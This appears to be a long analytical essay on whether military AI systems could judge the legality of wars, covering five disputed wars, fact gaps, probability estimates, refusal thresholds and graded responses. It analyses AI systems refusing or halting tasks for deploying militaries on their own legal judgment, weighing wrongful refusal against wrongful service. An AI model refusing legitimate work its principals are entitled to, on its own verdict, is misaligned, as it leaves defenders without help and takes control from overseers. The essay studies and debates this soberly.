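Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, agreed in June 2025 to set up a special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine. Its prosecutor can seek to indict a sitting president, but the case must then wait until the president leaves office. The tribunal has not yet tried anyone. The main criminal judgments on aggressive war are still those of the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals, where the victors of the Second World War tried the leaders of the defeated states.

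National courts mostly avoid ruling on whether a war is lawful. American judges tend to treat the decision to go to war as a political matter for the President and Congress. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that aggression was a crime under international law but not under English law. Protesters who had broken into military bases before the Iraq war therefore could not argue that they were preventing a crime, and the judges did not have to decide whether the war was lawful.

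### Governments and scholars

A system trained on the letters that states send to the Security Council under Article 51 would learn how governments justify force, which is a different skill from judging whether they are right. The letters are attractive as training data because they are public, dated and written in legal language. *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), an opinion by the US State Department's legal adviser defending the war on Iran, lists ten American letters sent between February 2021 and February 2024 and another sent in June 2025. But each letter gives the sender's own case. Other governments seldom reply, and their silence could mean that they agree, do not care or would rather not quarrel with the sender.

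Scholars publish within days and often disagree with their own governments. Their views carry some legal weight, since the ICJ's statute lets the Court consult leading writers as a secondary source, but scholars have no power to settle a dispute. Counting their opinions may also give a skewed result, because those who sign open letters are self-selected. *Three independent justifications*, a 2026 article defending the war on Iran, published on a Duke University site, calls the war's critics among academics and commentators "something of an echo chamber". That doesn't show the critics are wrong, but a developer who used a head count as ground truth would need some answer to the objection.

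### Kosovo and Iraq

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanians. The Security Council had not authorised the campaign, and no NATO member had been attacked. Britain argued that states may use force as an exceptional measure to avert a humanitarian catastrophe. Belgium argued much the same before the ICJ, while most of their allies avoided committing to a legal doctrine. Russia, China and India rejected the British and Belgian argument.

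On 26 March 1999 the UN Security Council rejected, by twelve votes to three, a Russian draft resolution demanding an end to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The vote did not establish that the bombing was lawful, because the Council can decline to condemn a war without authorising it. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO states, and the ICJ dismissed all ten cases without ruling on the bombing. In 2000 an independent commission of experts concluded that the war had been illegal but legitimate, and a yes-or-no label for lawfulness can record only that it was illegal.

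The legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on older Security Council resolutions. The United States, Britain and Australia argued that the Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990, that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended this authority, and that Iraq revived it by breaking the ceasefire's disarmament terms. Just Security points out that the United States did not rely on preventive self-defence, although many people believe it did. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war, and critics of the legal argument replied that only the Council could decide whether a breach justified a new war. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called the invasion illegal in 2004.

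British government lawyers disagreed about whether the 2003 invasion of Iraq was lawful. On 7 March 2003 the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised that there was a reasonable case for going to war without another UN resolution, but that it would be safest to get one. Ten days later he gave Parliament a short answer that left out his doubts. The Foreign Office's legal advisers thought the war was unlawful, and their deputy head, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned. A developer who treated "the government's lawyers" as the authority would get different answers depending on which department they asked and when. No international court ruled on the invasion, although a German court expressed doubts about its legality in 2005.

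### Ukraine

Russia reported its invasion to the Security Council by letter on 24 February 2022, the day it began, and claimed self-defence under Article 51. The letter enclosed a speech in which President Putin said that Russia was answering a threat from NATO's expansion and helping two breakaway regions of Ukraine, which Russia had recognised as states three days earlier. On 25 February Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring the invasion. On 2 March the General Assembly deplored Russia's "aggression" by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

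Ukraine also went to the ICJ. Russia had not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, so Ukraine relied on the Genocide Convention and argued that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide as a pretext for war. In March 2022 the judges ordered Russia to suspend its military operations while the case continued. In February 2024, however, they held that the convention gave them no power to decide whether Russia's use of force was lawful.

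The clearest of the five wars therefore has no court judgment on its legality, and the best available label is a vote held six days after the invasion. Support in these votes has not been stable. In February 2025 a resolution backing Ukraine received only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it. The two texts differed, but the facts of the February 2022 invasion had not changed.

### Venezuela

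On 3 January 2026 American forces struck targets in and around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Venezuelan officials said at least 80 people had died. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that "this was a law enforcement operation", according to the Buenos Aires Times article *UN says US operation in Venezuela undermined international law*.

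The Charter's ban on force has no exception for law enforcement, and a state may not make arrests in another country without that country's consent. The contributors to Just Security also reject a claim of self-defence based on drug trafficking, because trafficking has never counted as an armed attack. They agree that Maduro's last election was neither free nor fair, but say this makes no difference because only the government in effective control of a country can consent.

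The main American legal document is a memorandum of 23 December 2025 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive branch treats as binding. According to JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026), Assistant Attorney General Elliot Gaiser drafted it, and the Department released a heavily redacted version after the raid. It concerns the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. The Office has long held that a president may use force without Congress's approval if this serves the national interest and the operation's nature, scope and duration keep it short of "war in the constitutional sense".

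AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) reports that the lawyers found the operation would pass this test. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, a closer reading, finds them more evasive. The lawyers wrote that the President "likely could conclude" that the operation fell short of war, which left the decision to him. They acknowledged that ground troops usually count in favour of asking Congress, and that the force might meet up to 75 anti-aircraft sites on its way in. To assess the risk that the raid would lead to a longer war, they relied on an assurance that there was no contingency plan for heavy American losses or unrest in Venezuela.

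The lawyers wrote in the memorandum that they had "not reached a definitive conclusion about how international law would apply", a passage quoted in *Hypocrisy Implies a Moral Code* (Duroy and Trenta, 2026). They thought a conclusion was unnecessary because, in their view, international law does not restrict the President as a matter of domestic law in this kind of operation. According to Just Security's *Maduro Capture Operation and the President's Duty to Faithfully Execute U.N. Charter*, a much-criticised 1989 opinion from the same office took a similar view of the UN Charter.

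The facts the lawyers recorded, however, count against any claim of self-defence. They accepted that the operation would be an armed conflict under international law and that Venezuela had its own right to defend itself. They also noted that military commanders had not described Maduro's actions as a direct or imminent threat to American forces. A program applying the self-defence test to those facts would stop at the first question, whether there had been an armed attack. A developer who labelled the raid "lawful" because the Justice Department had approved it would be using the answer to a different question.

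Few governments defended the operation in legal terms. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) finds no justification for it. The paper reports that several speakers at the Security Council called the operation a breach of the UN Charter, including one speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, which the paper says has 125 member states. Britain and some others would not say that the United States had acted unlawfully, and spoke instead about Maduro's record. Argentina welcomed the raid. Maduro's trial is unlikely to settle whether the operation was lawful, because American courts try defendants regardless of how they were brought into the country.

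Duroy and Trenta argue that a state does more damage by offering no legal argument than by offering a bad one, because other states can only rebut an argument that has been made. The lack of an argument also makes it harder to label wars as lawful or unlawful, since there is no claim of self-defence to assess and the developer would have to write one for the United States before rejecting it.

### Iran

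The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Waltz claimed self-defence for the United States and on Israel's behalf. He described the war as the latest stage of an existing conflict and said that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. The State Department's fuller opinion followed on 21 April, almost two months into the war. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) criticised the delay.

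In that opinion the legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argues that the United States, Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since June 2025 at the latest, when Israel and then the United States struck Iran. He says the ceasefire that month was only a pause, because all sides kept preparing to fight. He does not claim that an Iranian attack was imminent, although President Trump had said that Iran was going to attack first. He then argues that a state in an ongoing conflict does not have to show necessity and proportionality again each time it acts. For this he cites a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, Brian Egan, who was talking about armed groups, and extends the principle to states.

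Most international lawyers who have written about the war reject this. The *Letter of Over 100 International Law Experts on Iran War* (2026) calls the strikes a clear violation of the Charter, since Iran had not attacked, no attack was imminent and the Council had not authorised force. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) is a more telling criticism because its authors are sympathetic to Israel's position and had accepted Israel's June 2025 campaign as part of a continuing defence against Iran and its allies. They think the ceasefires since then and the damage to Iran's nuclear programme make the same argument much harder to sustain in 2026. They consider the separate American claim even weaker.

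The dissenters are few but qualified. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) cites Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, and Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' senior military lawyer, for the view that the conflict was already under way. It adds that lawyers now judge imminence by context as well as time. Corn and three colleagues also published a reply to the experts' letter. Just Security's *The Iran–Israel–United States Armed Conflict In Focus Syllabus Supplement* (2026) lists the two together.

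Much of this dispute is about when the war began. If a developer records the attack of 28 February as the start of a new war, the United States must show that there was an actual or imminent armed attack, and it has trouble showing either. If the record starts in June 2025, or in 2024, when Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, the February strikes become one episode in a longer conflict, and the American argument has at least some basis. Whoever chooses the start date for each war therefore decides part of the legal question before the system evaluates it.

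Governments were less critical of the attack than the scholars were. Canada and Australia supported it, while Spain and Italy rejected its legality. Belgium's foreign minister said it did not comply with international norms but was justified for global security, which is close to the verdict on Kosovo. In Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), Rebecca Hamilton points out that Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia had all voted that week for an Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine. None of them condemned the American strikes that day.

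On 11 March 2026 the UN Security Council (2026) voted thirteen to none, with Russia and China abstaining, to condemn Iran's retaliatory attacks on the Gulf states. The resolution had 135 co-sponsors and does not mention the United States or Israel. Global Issues' *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (2026) reports that China complained the resolution left out the root cause of the conflict, and that a Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting failed. Many lawyers who condemn the American and Israeli strikes also consider Iran's attacks on its neighbours unlawful, so the resolution may well be right about them. But training a system on it would give the system a ruling against Iran and none against the United States or Israel, which started the war in February.

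No court has ruled on the war. Iran has brought a claim against the United States before a tribunal in The Hague under a 1981 agreement between the two countries, but according to The Truth International, that claim concerns the strikes of June 2025.

### One war, several labels

The answer for each of the five wars depends on whom the developer asks.

| War | Attacking government | Security Council | International courts | Most international lawyers |
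|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kosovo 1999** | Justified, often without a stated doctrine | No finding | No ruling on legality | Unlawful, though many call it legitimate |
| **Iraq 2003** | Lawful | No finding | No ruling | Unlawful |
| **Ukraine 2022** | Lawful | Draft vetoed | No ruling on legality | Unlawful |
| **Venezuela 2026** | Law enforcement, with no argument under the Charter | No finding | No ruling | Unlawful |
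| **Iran 2026** | Lawful | No finding on the United States or Israel | No ruling | Unlawful, with some dissent |

A developer who trusted the attacking governments would record none of these wars as unlawful, while one who trusted most scholars would record five. One who relied only on the Security Council and the courts would leave every row blank. Adding General Assembly resolutions would fill in the row for Ukraine but not those for Kosovo or Iraq, on which the Assembly passed no comparable resolution.

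The missing findings follow a pattern. A permanent member of the Council led or took part in every one of these wars, and each could veto a finding against itself. Allies also hold back criticism. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research and advocacy group, found that few Council members condemned the American and Israeli use of force against Iran as they condemned Iran's retaliation. A model that learned only from official findings would see examples of unlawful war mostly from weaker states without a powerful protector, and it might treat weakness as a sign of guilt.

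Scholarly opinion is the only source in the table that gives an answer for all five wars. It is probably the best guide to what the law says, because scholars have to give reasons and have no veto. But an army would object to relying on it. The United States, for example, does not accept the ICJ's threshold for an armed attack and is unlikely to buy a planning system that treats a letter from professors as decisive.

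### Only the manifest cases

A system would not have to settle the legality of every war if it refused to help only in cases of manifest aggression, the threshold in Article 8 bis. Hardly any independent lawyer defends Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Each of these wars also provides an example of lawful force, because the invaded country was entitled to defend itself. A test set built from such wars would be small, but it could show whether a system recognises the obvious cases, and a system that failed it should not be trusted with harder ones.

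Of the five disputed wars, the invasion of Ukraine meets the threshold on character, gravity and scale. Russia, which had not been attacked, sent a large army to overthrow the government and later declared parts of the country annexed. Kosovo probably does not meet the threshold. The bombing was extensive, but many of those who negotiated Article 8 bis wanted the word "manifest" to exclude interventions whose legality was open to honest dispute, and they had humanitarian cases like this one in mind.

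Iraq is harder to judge. The invasion was certainly grave and large, so the result depends on its character, which two lawyers serving the same government disagreed about. Goldsmith thought there was a reasonable case for the war, but Wilmshurst wrote in her resignation letter that an unlawful use of force on such a scale "amounts to the crime of aggression".

The illegality of the Venezuela raid is easier to show than that of the Iraq war, since the United States offered no argument under the Charter. But the attack on Caracas lasted less than half an hour. The raid killed about 80 people and removed a head of state, which is serious but far smaller in scale than an invasion. Because a breach's character alone is not enough under Article 8 bis, a lawyer could consider this breach obvious and still doubt that it was manifest in the statute's sense.

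Hamilton calls the attack on Iran "a textbook example of a manifest violation" of the Charter. RealClearWorld's *Trump and Netanyahu Have the Law, and the Facts, on Their Side* (2026) argues that it was not aggression, because the United States joined a war already in progress and so did not use force first. Resolution 3314 treats the first unlawful use of force as evidence of aggression, but this argument works only if the war was already in progress, as the State Department also claims. That claim is serious, because some experienced military lawyers support it and Iran had attacked Israel directly in 2024.

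The word "manifest" can therefore be defined in at least two ways that produce different checks. If it covers only large wars that no qualified independent lawyer defends, the system would refuse to serve Russia in Ukraine but would help the attackers in the other four wars. If most scholars are right about those four, the system would be right to refuse Russia and wrong to help the other attackers. If "manifest" instead covers any large war whose justification most lawyers reject, the system would also refuse to serve the attackers in Iraq and Iran, but the developer would again have to count how many lawyers are on each side.

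The narrower check is more likely to have reliable labels, and an army might even accept it, since it would rarely interfere. But most of the clear cases involve a large army crossing a border, so a model trained on them might learn to refuse whenever it detects a crossing, even when the army is defending its country. Ukrainian troops, for example, crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 while defending Ukraine against Russia's invasion, and their fuel schedule would have looked much like an invader's.

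## Uncertain facts and the cost of a wrong answer

Even an AI system with an agreed version of the law would need facts about the war to apply it. Ukraine's claim that it was defending itself in Kursk, for example, depends on Russia's full-scale invasion two and a half years earlier, which would not appear in the fuel schedule a logistics system works from. The state fighting the war holds many of these facts, and it also decides what information its software receives.

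### What reaches the system

An officer who asks a planning assistant for a fuel schedule might attach the operation order, a list of vehicles and a table of roads. The order may give a reason for the operation, but only in the words of the staff who wrote it. Armies keep classified networks apart from the public internet, so the assistant cannot check that reason against news reports or last night's Security Council debate unless someone has copied them across. Its training may not help either, because a language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, often months before anyone uses it, and the war may have begun after that date.

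Larger platforms have far more data. Palantir's Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since. They include drone video, radar and intercepted signals, which are mostly useful for finding and tracking things. They might show a missile launcher leaving its shelter, but they would provide little evidence of whether its government was close to accepting a peace offer. The language model inside Maven can work from a much narrower selection of data. One of its tools, for example, analyses documents that users upload.

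That model has been Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of its work in the Iran war differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps operators use Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon reportedly also uses AI in Iran to evaluate whether targeting is legal. That evaluation concerns individual strikes, and a system could do it correctly without considering whether the war is lawful.

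The way armies divide up their work has the same effect. In the sequence Defense One describes, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, with a list of places not to strike. A specialist then matches targets to weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences of the strikes, and other staff write the war plan and issue the orders. None of these people, including the lawyer, has the job of asking whether the war should happen. Software that helped with every step would receive a great deal of information about the war, but not the case for starting it.

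### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The strike raises questions of *jus in bello* and shows how a fact a state already has can fail to reach the people and software that need it.

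The school building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One. An American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, as The Decoder reports from a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the site several times afterwards without correcting the database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that public information showed a school there and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers with outdated information would still have had little reason to doubt that it was a military target.

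A legality check that relied on the same database would have had no better reason to question the strike. Reports disagree about how much over-reliance on AI contributed to it, but the record was wrong before any model used it. This error could happen without anyone lying, and deliberately false evidence would be a further, harder problem.

Anthropic could not have corrected the record either. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, but thought the company's principle that a human makes the final decision had been obeyed. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) fairly objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. Two months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company had told a federal appeals court that it could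 not see how Claude was used once the Pentagon deployed it and could not shut it down. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government's lawyer did not dispute in court that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model. Once a model is on a network like that, only the military can give it new information. The developer cannot supply a missing fact to a system that is refusing by mistake, and would not find out that another system should have refused.

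The facts that decide whether a war is lawful are usually harder to establish than what a building is used for. A satellite can photograph a wall, or tanks near a border, but it can't photograph the order that determines whether the tanks will cross.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Britain's legal argument for invading Iraq in 2003 shows what can happen when careful lawyers depend on someone else for the facts. Resolution 1441, which the Security Council passed in November 2002, gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation under Sir John Chilcot, found that the resolution's drafters had deliberately left unclear how serious a breach had to be and who would decide whether one had occurred.

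Lord Goldsmith advised Tony Blair that there was a reasonable case for war, but he was not confident a court would agree. A published *Summary* of his note shows that the argument needed "strong factual grounds" for concluding that Iraq had failed to take its opportunity, with "hard evidence" of non-compliance. In a passage that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, he told Blair to consider "extremely carefully" whether the evidence was good enough in light of the UN inspectors' latest reporting.

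A week later Goldsmith's office asked Blair's office to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches. Blair's office replied that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view". Goldsmith's opinion therefore depended on a fact supplied by the politician who wanted the opinion. The Inquiry thought that senior ministers should have examined the question themselves, on the basis of formal advice.

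The intelligence on Iraq's weapons was wrong. American-led investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The New Daily's *Britain went to war 'on flawed intelligence'* (2016) reports that Chilcot said British policy had rested on "flawed intelligence and assessments" that nobody had challenged. JURIST's *UK entry into Iraq War not justified* (2016) reports that the government had presented its judgements about the weapons with unjustified certainty, and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Chilcot's inquiry left it to an international court to decide whether the war was legal, but called the way the government had settled the war's legal basis "far from satisfactory".

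Part of the legal argument for invading Iraq may still hold even though the weapons were never found. Blair's office relied on Iraq's false statements in its declarations and its failure to cooperate fully, and a government can obstruct inspectors even when it has nothing to hide. But Goldsmith had also advised that any force must be proportionate, and it is hard to show that an invasion was a proportionate way to remove weapons that did not exist.

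If the British defence ministry had asked a modern language model about the war in March 2003, it would probably have given the model the intelligence assessments and the conclusion of the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, which would have supported each other. On 7 March, the day Goldsmith signed his long advice, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. His report would have given the model grounds for doubt, but without it the model could have reasoned perfectly and still reached the wrong answer.

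### What a claim of self-defence proves

Governments that start wars nearly always say they are defending themselves, so the claim does little to separate lawful wars from unlawful ones. Suppose that 40 of 100 wars are lawful, that every government fighting lawfully claims self-defence, and that 95 percent of those fighting unlawfully do too. The claim then appears in 97 wars, made up of all 40 lawful ones and 57 of the 60 unlawful ones. It should therefore raise the system's estimate of the chance that a war is lawful only from 40 percent to about 41 percent.

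The absence of a self-defence claim would matter much more. In this example it occurs only in unlawful wars, so it would show that the war is unlawful. It is less conclusive in real wars, because a state may have the Security Council's authorisation or another government's consent and not need to claim self-defence.

Evidence is better when an unlawful attacker would have trouble producing it. Suppose that 80 percent of lawful wars and 10 percent of unlawful ones have a confirmed report from neutral monitors that the other side fired first. Among the 100 wars, 32 lawful and 6 unlawful ones would have such a report, so a war with one would have about an 84 percent chance of being lawful.

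An army could also try to persuade the system by giving it many assessments. Suppose an intelligence assessment of an enemy attack is twice as likely to appear in a lawful war as in an unlawful one. One assessment raises the probability that the war is lawful from 40 to 57 percent, and three independent ones raise it to 84 percent. But if all three repeat the same informant, the probability should stay at 57 percent. The American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball, who was under German control and whom American analysts had almost no chance to question. A system that received several finished assessments without their sources could easily count him more than once.

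Any estimate of the probability that a war is lawful depends on a view of the law as well as on the facts. Suppose a war has a 70 percent chance of being lawful if proportionality depends on the aim of the defence, and a 10 percent chance if it depends on the harm from the attack. Someone who gives the two readings equal weight gets 40 percent, while someone who accepts only the first reading gets 70 percent.

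### When to refuse

A system that has to act on a probability can make two mistakes. It can help a state that is fighting unlawfully (wrongful service) or withhold help from one that is fighting lawfully (wrongful refusal). How sure the system should be before it refuses depends on which mistake is worse, and by how much.

Let *p* be the probability that the war is lawful, *A* the cost of wrongful service and *D* the cost of wrongful refusal. Assume that a correct decision costs nothing. If the system helps, it is wrong only when the war is unlawful, so the expected cost of helping is (1 − *p*)*A*. If it refuses, it is wrong only when the war is lawful, and the expected cost is *pD*. Refusing is better when

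*pD* < (1 − *p*)*A*

Adding *pA* to both sides gives *p*(*A* + *D*) < *A*, so the system should refuse when

*p* < *A*/(*A* + *D*)

The 41 percent from the invented wars can then lead to either decision.

| Cost of wrongful refusal, compared with wrongful service | Refuse when *p* is below | Decision at 41 percent |
|---|---|---|
| **One third as bad** | 0.75 | Refuse |
| **Equally bad** | 0.50 | Refuse |
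| **Three times as bad** | 0.25 | Help |
| **Fifty times as bad** | about 0.02 | Help |

The decision switches from refusing to helping when wrongful refusal becomes a little over 1.4 times as bad as wrongful service. Two people could therefore agree on the facts and the law but disagree about whether the system should help, because they differ on how bad each error is.

*A* and *D* should measure only the effects of the particular task, because the system controls only its own help. If competent staff can replace the fuel schedule in two days, refusing to produce it delays a lawful defender or an aggressor by about two days. The harm from that delay may be large or small, depending on how near the enemy is. In air defence, a wrongful refusal could kill the people under the missile, while helping an aggressor mostly protects people who did not choose the war, so a ratio of fifty to one or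 more might be reasonable. The same system could therefore refuse to produce the fuel schedule but keep tracking missiles, using the same estimate of the war's legality for both decisions.

The formula also assumes that *p* is well calibrated. A model that puts the probability of lawfulness at 41 percent for wars that are lawful 70 percent of the time will refuse too often, even if the costs are chosen carefully. Checking its calibration would take many past cases in which the lawfulness of the war is known, but few wars have a settled answer.

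### Who would set the costs

An engineer who never writes down *A* and *D* still chooses a ratio between them. For example, a rule to refuse only when the system is at least 90 percent sure that the war is unlawful implies that a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as wrongful service. Choosing such a rule also means deciding how much risk to impose on the people of the country under attack, though it might look like ordinary caution about software errors.

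The government that deploys the system has an interest in a high *D*. If it treats wrongful refusal as 99 times as bad as wrongful service, the system will refuse only when it estimates the probability that the war is lawful at below 1 percent, which in practice means almost never. The people who would suffer from wrongful service mostly live in another country and have no say in that choice. A developer has different interests, including its reputation and its contracts, but no more right to speak for them.

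Deeks and colleagues describe a related calculation for a state that expects an attack. The state would estimate the damage it may suffer if it waits, the damage it may cause if it strikes when no attack was coming, and the damage the enemy would probably inflict in reply. Health officials routinely weigh false alarms against missed cases, but Deeks and colleagues doubt that senior political and military officials do anything as detailed before using force. If so, a government that had to publish *A* and *D* would have to state a preference that it does not state now.

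A legislature is probably best placed to set the ratio for each kind of task, before any particular war is in view. Its members could debate air defence and fuel separately, and they would not yet know whether a high *D* would help their own country's defence or a president's military adventure. States could also agree on common ratios by treaty. A small country with a dangerous neighbour would resist a low *D*, with good reason, because it has more to lose if the software stops at the wrong moment. Whoever sets the ratios need not have the power to overrule the system in a given case.

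### Five possible responses

The formula treats refusal as all or nothing, but a system could do several things short of stopping, the mildest of which is to warn. The planner would produce the fuel schedule and add that it had found no evidence of an armed attack on its own side. A mistaken warning does little harm, so the system could issue one even when the war was probably lawful. But a system that received only the government's claim would put 97 of the 100 invented wars at 41 percent and attach much the same warning to each, so officers would soon stop reading the warnings.

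The system could also record the request, the stated reason for the operation and the evidence available at the time. This could help people investigate a war later, though it would not slow the war down. The Iraq Inquiry, for example, published its findings thirteen years after the invasion. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He was talking about strikes, but a record of why an army thought it was defending itself would also let people check that judgment. The record would have to be stored where the unit using the system could not delete it, and someone outside that unit would need permission to read it.

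A stronger response is to refer the question to a human lawyer and hold the task until an answer comes. Suppose either mistake does 100 units of harm, the delay does 10, and the lawyer always answers correctly. Under the formula, referral then minimizes expected harm when *p* is between 10 and 90 percent. The system would refuse without asking below 10 percent and help without asking above 90.

A military lawyer who receives the question can also be wrong, partly because, as Goldsmith's experience suggests, the lawyer may get the facts from the same government that gave them to the system. The referral is still useful if the lawyer can do what the software cannot, such as asking an intelligence agency about its source or reading the inspectors' report. It also needs a rule for what the planner does when nobody replies. If the planner carries on after a day without a reply, a war can go ahead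 because an office was too busy to answer. Waiting indefinitely can stop a lawful defence for the same reason.

The next step up is to decline new tasks while finishing those already under way. The system would finish the fuel plan for a convoy on the road, so that its drivers are not stranded, but would not plan the next advance. The strongest response is to stop altogether. Stopping gives an unlawful war the least help but does the most damage if the system is wrong, so it needs far stronger evidence than a warning does.

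### Before a war and during one

Refusal is most likely to help before fighting begins. The army is still on its own side of the border, nobody yet depends on the operation's supply plan, and a delay gives diplomats and lawyers time to act. If the war is unlawful, preventing it avoids more harm than interrupting it later. The law also allows some delay. Roscini notes that a state under attack need not respond at once and may take time to establish who attacked it or to try peaceful means. A state does not forfeit its right of self-defence by spending a day checking the facts, but if enemy tanks are already moving, they could capture a town in that time.

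Once a war has begun, other work depends on the system. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some idea of how quickly an army can come to rely on a model. Hours before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic had refused to permit its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Olson (2026) wrote in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems would take months. The military kept using it during the war because, according to a Washington Post report cited by The Decoder, it had become too important to remove. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, later complained in remarks quoted by CSIS that his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", and promised that this would not happen again.

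Because of that dependence, a refusal on 28 February would have had significant effects that were hard to predict, including on people who had no part in the decision to attack. Iran soon retaliated against the Gulf states. If an army uses one platform both to choose targets and to track incoming missiles, shutting it down could expose civilians in the countries that the missiles reach. Having several suppliers would reduce the harm to an army from a mistaken refusal, but it would also let an aggressor switch to another model and continue.

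A check that operates during a war therefore needs exceptions for air defence, evacuation and medical transport. It should also let the planner keep working on withdrawals, since an invading army needs fuel to leave. These exceptions can also help an aggressor fight. Good air defences let it fight for longer, and trucks that the planner releases for an evacuation can carry shells on the way back. The lives at risk would still justify helping with most of these tasks, but a designer should expect some of the help to support the offensive.

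A proportionate defence can become disproportionate as the war goes on, so the system would also have to keep revising its answer. In July 2026 the American commander for the region reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". A targeting platform would have that information, though it would lack most of the facts about how the war began. A nearly exhausted list would be a reason to ask what further strikes were defending against, though it would not prove that they were unnecessary.

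The answer can also change in the other direction. In October 2003 the Security Council authorised a multinational force to help keep order in Iraq. This did not make the March invasion lawful retroactively, but a system that had refused to help with the invasion would have needed to judge the foreign troops' new tasks afresh. Events such as a ceasefire, a Council decision, an advance into new territory or a change in the operation's stated purpose should trigger a new assessment. Between such events, small changes in the evidence could move the estimate back and forth across the threshold, and an army cannot plan around software that keeps stopping and resuming work. One remedy is to require a higher probability of lawfulness for resuming work than for continuing it.

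### Submarine B-59

In October 1962, Vasili Arkhipov judged that the explosions around submarine B-59 were not an attack, though he had less information than most planning systems would have. Leys adds that the temperature inside had reached 45 degrees Celsius, that the Americans did not know the submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, and that Soviet protocols required Arkhipov's consent for a launch.

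He was right about the explosions, but holding fire would have been the better choice even if he had been much less sure. Suppose he had thought it 90 percent likely that the Americans were trying to sink the submarine. Holding fire during a real attack could have led to the loss of the submarine and its crew, while firing a nuclear torpedo by mistake could have started a nuclear war. If the second mistake was a thousand times as bad as the first, he should have refused to fire unless he was more than 99.9 percent sure of the attack. When one mistake is that much worse than the other, a decision-maker with poor information can choose restraint without first working out what is happening.

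Few tasks in a legality check resemble Arkhipov's decision. He was deciding about a single weapon, not about whether the Soviet Union was acting lawfully in the crisis. After holding fire, the crew could still have launched later if the evidence had changed, whereas a country whose planning software withholds fuel during an invasion may have no later chance to use it. His refusal counted because the rules gave him a veto, which software would have only if someone granted it. The accounts of the incident also rely heavily on later recollections, which disagree about how close the crew came to firing.

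B-59 is famous partly because restraint worked. In May 1987 the American frigate *Stark* did not fire on an Iraqi jet approaching it in the Gulf, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of the crew. The following year another American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacker, killing all 290 people on board.

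## What current models do when asked about the law of war

On 9 December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff a chat assistant. Google Cloud (2025) announced that the site would offer a government version of its Gemini model to 3 million civilian and military personnel for unclassified work. Wilkins reports in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI* that someone tested the assistant with a legal question within minutes of the launch. The user posed as a commander who had ordered a missile strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, then a second strike to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage, and asked whether any of this violated department policy. The assistant replied that several of the actions would violate both policy and the laws of armed conflict. It called the order to kill the survivors "unambiguously illegal" and said a service member would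 have to disobey it.

The question closely followed a real case. On 2 September 2025, American forces struck a boat that the government said was smuggling drugs, then killed two survivors with a second strike. *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike* (Anderson and Orpett, 2025) describes a week of uproar in Washington over a newspaper report about the order, just before GenAI.mil opened.

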